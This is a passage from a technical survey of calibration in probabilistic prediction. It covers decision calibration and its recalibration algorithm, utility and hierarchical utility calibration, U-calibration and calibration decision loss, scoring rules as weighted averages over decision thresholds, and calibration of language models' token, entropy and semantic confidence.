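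$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Big\|\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat p(X)-Y)\,\mathbf 1\{\delta(\hat p(X))=a\}\big]\Big\|_2 .$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for the rest, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so the boundaries between the groups are flat. The test finds the largest sum over all divisions with flat boundaries and compares it with a tolerance $\epsilon$. Such divisions can fit noise only to a limited extent, so with $N$ samples the estimate is off by at most about $K^{3/2}C/\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of samples needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of classes instead of exponentially.

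This saving depends on the tolerance. If the sum had to be exactly zero, even two actions would be enough to force full distribution calibration. Suppose a predictor has finitely many outputs. A flat boundary can separate an output at a corner of the set from all the others, so some two-action user takes one action for that output and the other action for the rest. The average error at that output must therefore be zero. The same argument then applies to a corner of the remaining set, and so on until no outputs are left.

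If decision calibration allows some tolerance, a predictor can pass despite large errors at every output, as long as there are many outputs and their errors are unrelated. The earlier argument about sample sizes used such a predictor. It had a huge number of output distributions, and the label never varied for a given output. In any group of outputs with flat boundaries, the errors almost cancel. The only improvement that decision calibration overlooks here is memorising the label for every output. This would avoid all loss, but nobody could do it in practice because they would need to have seen nearly all the outputs before.

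Zhao and colleagues argue that, for any one user with $K$ actions, their requirement is as good as distribution calibration. They replace each output with the average of the outputs that lead that user to the same action. The new predictor has at most $K$ outputs, is distribution calibrated and recommends the same actions as before. However, averaging can remove useful distinctions. For a user with 0–1 loss, it turns rain forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.7. If the true frequencies are 0.4 and 1, the new forecast is calibrated, but the user can no longer identify the 0.4 cases, where predicting no rain would be better.

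### The recalibration algorithm

The same sum tells the provider how to correct a predictor that fails the test. The algorithm repeats three steps on a set of labelled examples:

1. Find the division into $K$ groups with the largest sum of average errors. Stop if the sum is within the tolerance.
2. For each group, compute the average of $Y-\hat p(X)$, which is the amount by which the predictions are off.
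3. Add this average to every prediction in the group, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid distribution.

For the 0.4/0.6 predictor and $K=2$, the worst division separates the two forecasts. Their average errors are −0.2 and +0.2, so one round changes the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8, which calibrates the predictor. With more outputs, a group usually contains predictions with different errors, and the algorithm needs more rounds. Each round reduces the squared error, which can't fall below zero, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after at most about $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The corrected predictor's squared error is no higher than the original's, up to sampling error. This rules out the trivial solution of always predicting the overall class frequencies, unless the original was no better.

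The worst division is hard to find because moving a boundary slightly often changes nothing. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use soft groups, to which each input belongs in varying degrees, and search by gradient descent. Because soft groups overlap, the algorithm has to compute all the corrections together by inverting a $K\times K$ matrix. Tang and colleagues point out that estimating this inverse from data can take an unbounded number of samples if the matrix is nearly singular. They add a term that stabilises the inverse. The number of samples their version needs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^6$ for a direct adaptation of the original algorithm.

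### The experiments of 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. Their classifier, a DenseNet-121 network, was about 90% accurate. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. For one loss function based on medical knowledge, with the actions "treat" and "don't treat", the true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration and almost the same afterwards.

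They also drew 500 random loss functions with $K=3$ actions, sampling each value from a normal distribution. For each function, they measured the loss gap under its own best-action rule. Because temperature scaling helped all the methods, they applied it before running their algorithm. Both the average and largest gaps fell within about five rounds. The drop was larger than with Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities of all the classes. The loss itself improved only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40% on average and squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions, the algorithm began to overfit sooner.

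On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they recalibrated pretrained networks with 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000. They varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the algorithm still reduced the loss gap, but by less, and it needed more rounds and was more likely to overfit. Accuracy rose by 0.30% on average and squared error fell by 0.00173. Dirichlet calibration also worked with ten classes, but with 1,000 its loss gap was too large for the chart.

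These results are much stronger evidence for accurate loss estimates than for better decisions. A predictor can have a large loss gap and still recommend mostly the right actions, so closing the gap may not reduce the loss by much. The losses were also drawn at random, as if all patterns were equally plausible, whereas real losses tend to have structure, such as missing a melanoma being worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

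### A small sample but a hard search

Even when a polynomial number of samples is enough to find violations of decision calibration, the computation may be slow. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably find these violations in time polynomial in the number of classes, even with only two actions. They show that such an algorithm would also solve a well-known hard problem, which is to find a rule that predicts the noisy +1 or −1 labels of a set of points about as well as the best flat boundary.

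The proof turns each point into a prediction that leaves room to shift probability between the first two classes. If the point's label is +1, the first class is more frequent than predicted and the second is less frequent. If the label is −1, the reverse is true. A group of points with a large average error therefore has mostly the same label, so finding the miscalibration amounts to learning to predict the labels.

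This concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with the experiments, in which gradient descent found useful corrections. But it limits what a provider can certify. If the search finds no violation, the predictor may be decision calibrated, or the search may have missed the worst division.

Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration, a requirement that avoids the sharp boundaries. It weights the errors by functions that change gradually with a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities. The total probability predicted for any subset of the classes, such as all animals, must then be close to that of some calibrated yes-or-no predictor. They give an algorithm that tests for an error of $\alpha$ in time $C^{O(1/\alpha)}$, which is polynomial in the number of classes $C$ for a fixed $\alpha$, but the exponent grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. They also prove, under similar assumptions,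 that no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in both $C$ and $1/\alpha$.

The gradual weights make the requirement less suitable for users with a sharp threshold. The forecaster who says 0.501 on days that turn out dry and 0.499 on days that turn out wet has a projected smooth calibration error of only about 0.002, because forecasts this close together have nearly the same weight and their errors cancel. But a user who predicts rain when the forecast is above 0.5, and dry weather otherwise, is wrong every day.

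Tang and colleagues instead assume that users shift gradually between actions. They study numerical outcomes, such as investment returns, where a risk-averse person's loss is not linear in the outcome. It is common to describe such an outcome by $m$ features in which the loss is linear, but $m$ may be very large. They prove that if users always take the best action, the number of samples needed to test decision calibration grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$. If users choose actions with probabilities that fall smoothly as the expected loss rises, the number of samples no longer depends on $m$. Economists use this model for people who sometimes choose a slightly worse option, but it is a less natural description of software that always picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

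### Comparing predicted and realised utility

Instead of searching over all the decisions someone might face, a provider can test the one it knows about in more detail. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, do this with a utility $u(q,y)$, which is the benefit from using the prediction $q$ when the outcome is $y$. The utility already includes the user's choice of action, so for a decision task it can be the negative of the loss. Let $v(X)$ be the utility that the user expects from the prediction for $X$. The utility calibration error is

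$$\sup_I\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(u(\hat p(X),Y)-v(X))\,\mathbf 1\{v(X)\in I\}\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals of expected utility. The error is small if users who expect a benefit in a certain range receive about that benefit on average, or if such cases are rare. Searching over all intervals avoids the arbitrary bins of the usual ECE estimate.

The table compares four predictors for a user with 0–1 loss. Each predictor makes two forecasts equally often. The extra loss is the decision loss of miscalibration.

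| Forecast → true frequency | Expected loss | Incurred loss | Loss gap | Utility calibration error | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 → 0.2, 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 → 0, 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.4, 0.8 → 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 → 0, 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Utility calibration detects the errors of the 0.2/0.6 and 0.6/0.8 predictors because the user expects a different loss at each forecast. It misses the errors of the 0.3/0.7 predictor. The user predicts no rain at 0.3 and rain at 0.7, but expects a loss of 0.3 either way. Their actual loss is 0 at one forecast and 0.6 at the other, which averages to the expected 0.3. A test that grouped the days by action would detect these errors, but it would miss those of the 0.6/0.8 predictor, for which the user always takes the same action.

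Hegazy and colleagues say they aim for reliable estimates of utility rather than optimal decisions. They do prove a limited guarantee for users who go ahead only when the expected utility is above some level. Such a user can gain at most twice the utility calibration error from any rescaling of the expected utilities that keeps them in the same order.

The test's main advantage is its efficiency. For a single utility, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of classes, and searching over intervals takes about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ samples. For a large family of utilities, finding the worst one can again be computationally hard. Hegazy and colleagues therefore draw utilities at random from the family and report the whole distribution of errors. This shows how often a user would be badly misled, but it may miss the worst case.

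They tested this approach on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with the thousand classes of ImageNet. They also recalibrated the model by repeatedly finding the interval with the largest error and correcting the predictions in it, a method they call patching. The utilities for patching covered the probability of each single class and whether the true class was among the top $k$. The last column below gives the largest utility calibration error over these same utilities:

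| Method | Squared error | ECE for the top class | Utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.225 | 0.0945 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.0212 | 0.0452 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.0346 | 0.0374 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.0317 | 0.0541 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.0138 | 0.0261 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.0111 | 0.0221 |

Patching, the only method that targets utility calibration error, has the lowest, as expected. Dirichlet calibration comes close and has a lower squared error. The order changes for other utilities. Vector scaling, which rescales and shifts each class's score separately, is the best method for 1,500 random utilities that depend on the rank of the true class, but the worst of the recalibration methods when each class has a random fixed payoff. A method that a provider chooses for its results on one family of utilities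 may therefore be a bad choice for another.

### Errors that cancel within a hierarchy

Utility calibration adds up everything that affects a user's benefit, so errors in different parts of a prediction can cancel. In *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) examine this problem for classes that form a tree, such as species within genera or diseases within groups. They prove that the difference between realised and expected utility equals the sum of one contribution from each branching point. In one example, contributions of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel.

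For instance, suppose a drug helps all patients who have a bacterial infection or the first of two types of viral infection, but none who have the second. A model gives a 40% chance of a bacterial infection and 30% for each viral type, so the expected chance that the drug helps is $0.4+0.3=0.7$. In fact, 60% of these patients have a bacterial infection and 10% have the treatable viral type, so the drug helps $0.6+0.1=0.7$ of them. The model underestimates bacterial infections by 0.2 and overestimates the treatable viral type by 0.2, and these errors cancel. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug therefore gets the right estimate of its benefit, but a doctor who needs to know whether an infection is bacterial would be misled, because the model gives 40% when the true rate is 60%.

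Hierarchical utility calibration checks the contribution of each branching point separately, within the same intervals of expected utility. It skips branching points that don't affect the utility. The ordinary utility calibration error is at most the largest contribution times the number of relevant branching points. Futami and colleagues give a correction algorithm, HUC-Boost, that changes the probabilities at one branching point at a time. In the drug example, it could raise the predicted probability of a bacterial infection without changing the relative probabilities of the viral types.

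They first tested it on a synthetic medical tree with eight outcomes and three decisions, using between 250 and a million labels and 200 random starting predictions. HUC-Boost and a version that corrects only the total utility reduced the ordinary utility calibration error about equally. Only HUC-Boost steadily reduced the errors at the branching points as the number of labels grew. These errors remained with the other version because it doesn't correct errors that cancel out in the total.

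The tests on real data used photographs of 30 species from the iNaturalist collection and records of seriously ill hospital patients, with six types of classifier for each. HUC-Boost substantially reduced the errors at the branching points on both datasets. It needed far fewer corrections when the researchers first applied temperature scaling or another standard method to the whole distribution. But on the species data, adding HUC-Boost to vector scaling lowered average accuracy from 48.9% to 47.8%.

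HUC-Boost is most useful when someone wants to find and repair the part of a model that causes an error, or when different users rely on different levels of the tree. A user who needs only the total benefit gains little from it. It also requires the tree and utilities to be fixed in advance. As with ordinary utility calibration, accurate estimates of the benefit don't guarantee that the user has chosen the best action.

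## Calibration when the decision is not known in advance

A public weather service can't list the decisions that depend on its forecasts. One person is choosing a coat, another is deciding whether to pour concrete, and a third is setting an insurance premium from hundreds of possible prices. Decision calibration covers only a chosen set of losses and decision rules, and it needs more samples as the number of actions grows. Without such a set, a service can still make sure that no user loses much by trusting the forecasts, or it can judge which decisions are plausible and keep the average loss over those low.

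A worst-case guarantee needs a limit on the losses, since doubling every loss also doubles the harm. The worst cases below therefore cover all tasks with losses between 0 and 1. Outcomes are binary unless stated otherwise.

### U-calibration

A forecast can have a better average score than another and still lead some users to worse decisions. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, give the example of a forecaster whose only forecasts are 0% and 100%. It rains on half of the days, and the forecast is right on 80% of the wet days and 80% of the dry ones. Its squared error is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every day. Suppose a person loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by lacking one on a wet day. With the constant 50% forecast, this person always carries an umbrella and loses 0.05 on average. If they trust the 0% and 100%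 forecasts instead, they get wet on a tenth of all days and carry the umbrella needlessly on another tenth, which doubles their average loss to 0.1.

For any bounded proper scoring rule, including squared error, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that score about as well as the constant forecast under that rule but much worse under some other rule, and so are much worse for some other user.

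They propose to check all users at once. Let $\beta$ be the overall frequency of the event, or base rate. The U-calibration error is the most that any user loses by following the forecasts instead of acting on $\beta$ every time:

$$\mathrm{UCal}=\sup_\ell\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,\delta_\ell(\hat p(X)))-\ell(Y,\delta_\ell(\beta))\big].$$

If the error is zero, nobody would be better off ignoring the forecasts and relying on the base rate. Calibrated forecasts have zero error, and in general the error is at most twice the ECE.

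Forecasts can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. Hu and Wu describe a predictor that forecasts 1/4 on half of the days, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. A user with a threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 makes the right choice every day. Users with thresholds below 1/4 always act and those with thresholds above 3/4 never act, just as they would if the forecast were always the base rate of 1/2. No user does worse than with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero, yet every forecast is off by 1/4. A user with a threshold just below 1/4 acts needlessly on half of the days, even though the forecasts differ between those days and the days when the event happens.

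### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu compare the trusting user with one who knows the ideal map, not with one who ignores the forecasts. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest decision loss of miscalibration over all bounded tasks:

$$\mathrm{CDL}=\sup_\ell\;\mathbb E\,D_\ell\big(\hat p(X),f^*(\hat p(X))\big).$$

It is zero only for calibrated predictors. It is also at least as large as the U-calibration error, because the ideal map is the best possible reinterpretation of the forecasts, and replacing every forecast with the base rate is one such reinterpretation.

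Searching over every possible task sounds hopeless, but a yes-or-no outcome leaves little room for variety. For a given task, plot the lowest attainable expected loss against the probability of the event. Each action contributes a straight line, so the plot consists of straight pieces with a corner wherever the best action changes. A threshold task has a single corner, at $c$. Any other task behaves like a sum of threshold tasks, one for each corner:

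$$D_\ell(q,r)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{c_i}(q,r).$$

Here $D_{c_i}$ is the decision loss in the task with costs $c_i$ and $1-c_i$, and $w_i$ is how much the slope falls at that corner. The slope of a line is the action's loss when the event happens minus its loss when it doesn't, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weights therefore add up to at most 2, and no bounded task has a decision loss more than twice the largest among threshold tasks. For tasks with infinitely many actions, an integral replaces the sum.

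Users of the 0.4/0.6 predictor, whose true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, lose at most 0.1 by relying on it in any threshold task, so its CDL is at most 0.2. The loss can come arbitrarily close to 0.2 in a task with three options: answer yes, answer no, or abstain. A wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining loses slightly less than 0.4. At either forecast, answering has an expected loss of 0.4, so the user abstains every day. Had they known the true frequencies, they would have answered, with an expected loss of 0.2. This task has corners just below 0.4 and just above 0.6, and each contributes almost 0.1 to the difference.

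The same reasoning gives the values for other predictors. Where the table shows two forecasts, they are equally common.

| Forecast → true frequency | ECE | U-calibration error | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 → 0, 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 → 0.2, 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 → 0.2, 1 → 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.4/0.6 predictor and the forecaster who gives only 0% and 100% have the same ECE, the same CDL and the same information about which days are wet. Their U-calibration errors differ because the first is too cautious and the second is overconfident. Suppose the loss from abstaining is almost zero. Someone who trusts the overconfident forecasts always answers and loses 0.2 on average, while someone who knows only the base rate abstains and loses almost nothing. Users of the cautious forecasts miss some useful information, but they never do worse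 than they would with the base rate alone.

### How far the ECE can mislead

Hu and Wu prove that the ECE limits the worst-case loss from both sides:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{CDL}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

For the upper bound, a threshold task has a decision loss only if $c$ lies between the forecast $q$ and the frequency $r$. The loss is then $|r-c|$, which is at most $|r-q|$. Since the weights of the threshold tasks add up to at most 2, the decision loss of any bounded task is at most $2|r-q|$ at that forecast, and averaging over forecasts gives $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$. For the lower bound, the decision loss of reporting a probability under squared error is the average squared gap. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the loss for this task is at least $\mathrm{ECE}^2$.

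An ECE of 0.1 is therefore compatible with a CDL anywhere between 0.01 and 0.2, depending on how the errors are distributed. The last row of the table has a single forecast, and a user with a threshold just above 0.5 is wrong every time, so the CDL reaches the upper bound. At the other extreme, suppose there are 100 equally common forecasts, from 0.01 to 1, and each is 0.01 higher than the true frequency. The ECE is 0.01, but any given threshold lies between forecast and frequency for only one of the hundred. A threshold user therefore loses at most 0.01 on 1% of the days, or 0.0001 on average, and the CDL is at most twice that. A low ECE ensures that no user loses much from miscalibration, but users may also lose little when the ECE is higher.

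Kleinberg and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes, forecasts can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. With four or more outcomes, no family of tasks with a fixed number of parameters can serve the purpose that threshold tasks serve for two outcomes. Hu and Wu show that the worst case, the CDL, can still be computed with a linear program whose size grows polynomially with the number of outcomes and the number of distinct forecasts.

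### Forecasting one day at a time

The difference between these measures matters most when the forecaster must publish a probability each day and can't assume the future resembles the past. Theorists imagine an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and chooses the weather. If the method is deterministic, the opponent can make it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and wet otherwise, which makes the ECE at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can still bring the ECE towards zero.

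Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee an ECE that shrinks faster than $T^{-0.472}$ over $T$ days, and the best method known when Hu and Wu wrote achieved little better than $T^{-1/3}$. Hu and Wu's algorithm guarantees an expected CDL of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. Kleinberg and colleagues had already achieved a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the U-calibration error, the same as the best rate for a forecaster who knows the user's losses in advance.

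The CDL can fall faster because each user is affected only by errors near their own threshold. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced probabilities equally often and each is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. For a user with a given threshold, only the 20 or so probabilities within 0.1 of it can lead to the wrong decision. Even if all of them do, the user loses about 0.05 on average on the days they are forecast, so the overall loss is at most about 0.01. The faster rate is an advantage over long runs. At a million days, the CDL rate of $\log T/\sqrt T$ is still about 0.014, while the ECE rate of $T^{-1/3}$ is 0.01, so which guarantee is stronger depends on the constants that these rates omit.

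### Scoring rules as averages over users

The worst-case task may be one that nobody faces. The other approach is to average over thresholds, and ordinary scoring rules already do this. Let $S_c(q,y)$ be the loss of a user with threshold $c$ who trusts the forecast $q$ when the outcome is $y$. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of these losses, up to terms that don't depend on the forecast:

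$$S(q,y)=\int_0^1 S_c(q,y)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, credit this representation to earlier work that includes Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) and a 2005 paper on loss functions by Buja, Stuetzle and Shen. The squared error of a probability, or Brier score, has constant weight $w(c)=2$. To see why, suppose the event doesn't happen. Every user with a threshold below $q$ acted needlessly and loses $c$, so the integral is $\int_0^q 2c\,dc=q^2$. If the event happens, every user with a threshold above $q$ failed to act and loses $1-c$, which gives $(1-q)^2$. The log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, has weight $1/(c(1-c))$.

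The decision losses caused by miscalibration add up in the same way. The 0.4/0.6 predictor's average loss over evenly spread thresholds is 0.02. Multiplying this by the Brier score's weight of 2 gives 0.04, the squared gap between forecast and frequency. With the log-loss weight, the total is about 0.092, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between frequency and forecast.

A researcher who compares models by one of these scores therefore makes an assumption about the users, perhaps without noticing. The table shows how much weight each assumption gives to four thresholds. These weights can be meaningfully compared only within a row. The last row shows an alternative that Schneider and colleagues propose.

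| Score | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log loss | 101 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Beta(2, 10) weight | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0.11 | almost 0 |

Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind the usual scores pathological. The log loss puts unlimited weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error matters very little compared with the other and the same action is right in nearly every case. Accuracy puts all its weight on $c=0.5$, as if a missed disease were no worse than an unnecessary treatment. These criticisms are fair, but "pathological" seems too harsh for the Brier score, whose even weights are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the users. People rarely know that little, though. In medical screening a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, yet the Brier score gives half its weight to users for whom a false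 alarm is worse.

### Decision-alignment and prior-weighted metrics

To find out which metrics correspond to any such average, Schneider and colleagues define decision-alignment. Take a family of tasks with a parameter $\theta$, such as the threshold, and let $L_\theta(f,y)$ be the average loss from acting on a model's forecasts $f$ when the outcomes are $y$. A metric $M$ is decision-aligned with the family if there are non-negative weights $\pi$ such that, for any fixed outcomes, some strictly increasing function $h_y$ satisfies

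$$h_y\big(M(f,y)\big)=\int L_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \quad\text{for all } f.$$

For threshold tasks, the Brier score, the log loss and accuracy each rank models in exactly the same order as a weighted average of their losses, including ties.

No weighting of threshold users' losses reproduces the ECE. A threshold user's total loss is a sum over separate cases, so if changing one forecast helps, it helps regardless of the other forecasts. The ECE pools cases in bins, so the effect of changing one forecast depends on the others in its bin. Suppose three days share the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, and it rains on two of them. The forecasts are 0.64 for one of the wet days and 0.68 for each of the other two days. Their average is 2/3, which equals the frequency of rain, so the bin has no error. Raising the 0.64 to 0.67 can't hurt any threshold user, because it rained that day, but it creates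 an error of 0.01. If the other two forecasts had been 0.65, the same change would have reduced the error from 0.02 to 0.01.

As an alternative, the researchers suggest stating the weights openly. Their prior-weighted utility metrics average the loss over a family of tasks, using a distribution over the task parameter that someone has chosen as plausible. For threshold tasks they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, with density $110\,c(1-c)^9$. It peaks at $c=0.1$, and 90% of its mass lies between about 0.03 and 0.36. Over that range, a miss is between 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. For users whose thresholds follow this distribution, the 0.4/0.6 predictor's miscalibration causes an average loss of about 0.010, half the 0.020 for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

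To test the metrics, the researchers trained ten classifiers on each of five standard datasets and ranked them by each metric and by their losses in sampled threshold tasks. They compared each metric's ranking with the ranking by loss using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Depending on the dataset, the median $\tau$ was 0.58 to 0.80 for the prior-weighted metric, 0.50 to 0.69 for the log loss, 0.45 to 0.72 for the Brier score, and 0.16 to 0.61 for the ECE. The prior-weighted metric had an advantage because the researchers drew the test thresholds from the same Beta distribution that the metric uses. But it remained among the best when they moved the peak of the test distribution to 0.2, 0.5 and even 0.9.

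A harder test is a decision that doesn't fit the assumed family. In one case study, the operator of a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if the farm produces more or less than promised. A bidding rule from earlier work abstains in some hours when the forecast is too uncertain. The researchers trained their regression models on data from June to November 2024, simulated the bids for December, and resampled the days of that month 100 times. They then compared the ranking by each metric with the ranking by income:

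| Metric | Median $\tau$ | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error of the point forecast | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE, adapted to prediction intervals | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues describe their metrics as the only ones with a stable positive relation to income. The figures don't support this, because all the ranges include zero and a $\tau$ of 0.16 means the metric orders about 58% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One month at one farm is too little data to tell these metrics apart. A second case study, on approving credit, is closer to a threshold task, though the costs vary by customer. The threshold metric had the strongest relation to the lender's results there, even though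 the thresholds in one of the two datasets differed markedly from the assumed distribution. In a third case study, on choosing loans within a fixed budget, the metric designed for such selections came second.

### Should a calibration error rank models?

The ECE fails to rank models correctly. Ferrer and Ramos argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2025) that no calibration error is suitable for ranking models, even one that takes decisions into account, because calibration errors leave out refinement. They recommend comparing models by expected proper scores instead.

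The objection applies to the CDL too. Like the ECE, it is zero for the constant forecast of 0.5 but 0.2 for the 0.4/0.6 predictor, so it would rank the constant forecast first. But a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 0.25 a day with the constant forecast and only 0.1 with the 0.4/0.6 predictor. Any measure that is zero for all calibrated predictors has this defect. U-calibration has it too, since its error is zero for both of these predictors although one is much more useful.

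The best defence of the CDL is that Hu and Wu define it as the most that any user could gain from recalibration, not as a measure of total loss. It is correctly zero for the constant forecast, because all of that forecast's excess loss is refinement loss. A user choosing between models as they stand should compare total losses, but one who can recalibrate them also needs to know how much of each loss recalibration would remove.

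The better model can differ between these two questions. The 0.4/0.6 predictor has a squared error of 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated rival that forecasts 0.26 on half of the days and 0.74 on the other half has a squared error of about 0.19, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to use the forecasts unchanged. Someone with enough past outcomes to estimate the ideal map can reduce the 0.4/0.6 predictor's error to 0.16, which makes that predictor the better choice.

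## Recalibrating a language model's answers before choosing one

Estimating the ideal map requires counting how often each outcome follows a given forecast. This is simple for rain, which has two outcomes. But a language model that rates a text from 0 to 4 may write "4", "Four out of four" or "Excellent, so top marks", which are different outputs with the same meaning. Recalibrating such a model therefore requires first deciding which of its probabilities to compare with which frequencies.

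### Tokens and whole strings

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, these probabilities are usually well calibrated. In a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" can be the whole answer, so its probability is also the probability of the answer. In an open question, the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". No single token probability measures the model's confidence that the capital is Paris.

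The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, so almost no string would occur often enough for researchers to compare its probability with its frequency. But they can check a summary of the whole distribution. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss. The entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to text it generates, and the log loss is the same average for text written by people. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. In decision terms, the difference between them is a loss gap, because the entropy is the log loss that the model's own distribution predicts and the log loss on human text is the loss it incurs.

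Cao and colleagues measured this gap in four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, as they continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The entropy was too high, and the gap grew as the text got longer, because a model continues from its own earlier mistakes. Larger models were not much better on Wikipedia passages and stories. At the typical rate of improvement for such text, reducing the error tenfold would take about $10^{10}$ times as much data. Practitioners can reduce the entropy by sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more probable tokens, or by training the model to follow instructions. Both raise the log loss on human text, meaning the model covers less of what people write. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could calibrate the entropy without raising the log loss, but it would need a separate predictor for every step and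 every candidate token.

An entropy-calibrated model can still give answers the wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives 50% to each of two one-token answers, and the first is always right. Its entropy and its log loss are both $\log 2$, so the gap between them is zero. Yet the ideal map would give 100% to the first answer.

### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question from the model, then group them by meaning, using simple text rules or another language model, so that differently worded answers can count as the same. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. Semantic calibration is confidence calibration applied to these meanings instead of classes. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group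 has the correct meaning 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

They ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Models trained further to follow instructions were often less well calibrated, and were typically overconfident. Calibration was also poor when models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Base models that did this were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of their sampled answers differed from it.

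Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training loss. If a model has 70% confidence on questions where its answer is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its log loss by giving slightly less probability to every string with the most probable meaning. They prove that a model is confidence calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss, and conjecture that training finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among the meanings. A model can usually do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when it has to solve a problem step by step. To test the idea, they trained small additions to five base models to predict each model's own distribution of answers. Where the additions predicted this distribution well, the original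 model tended to be well calibrated.

The explanation doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of minimising log loss. Suppose that, for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives them in these proportions is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while one that always gives the first is right 60%. Rewarding right answers therefore favours the second model, which has 100% confidence but 60% accuracy.

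Calibration-aware reinforcement learning changes the reward. The model can state a confidence $c$ with its answer, for instance, and lose the squared error of that confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\big]=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

This is highest when $c=p$. The model also still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because $p^2$ rises with $p$.

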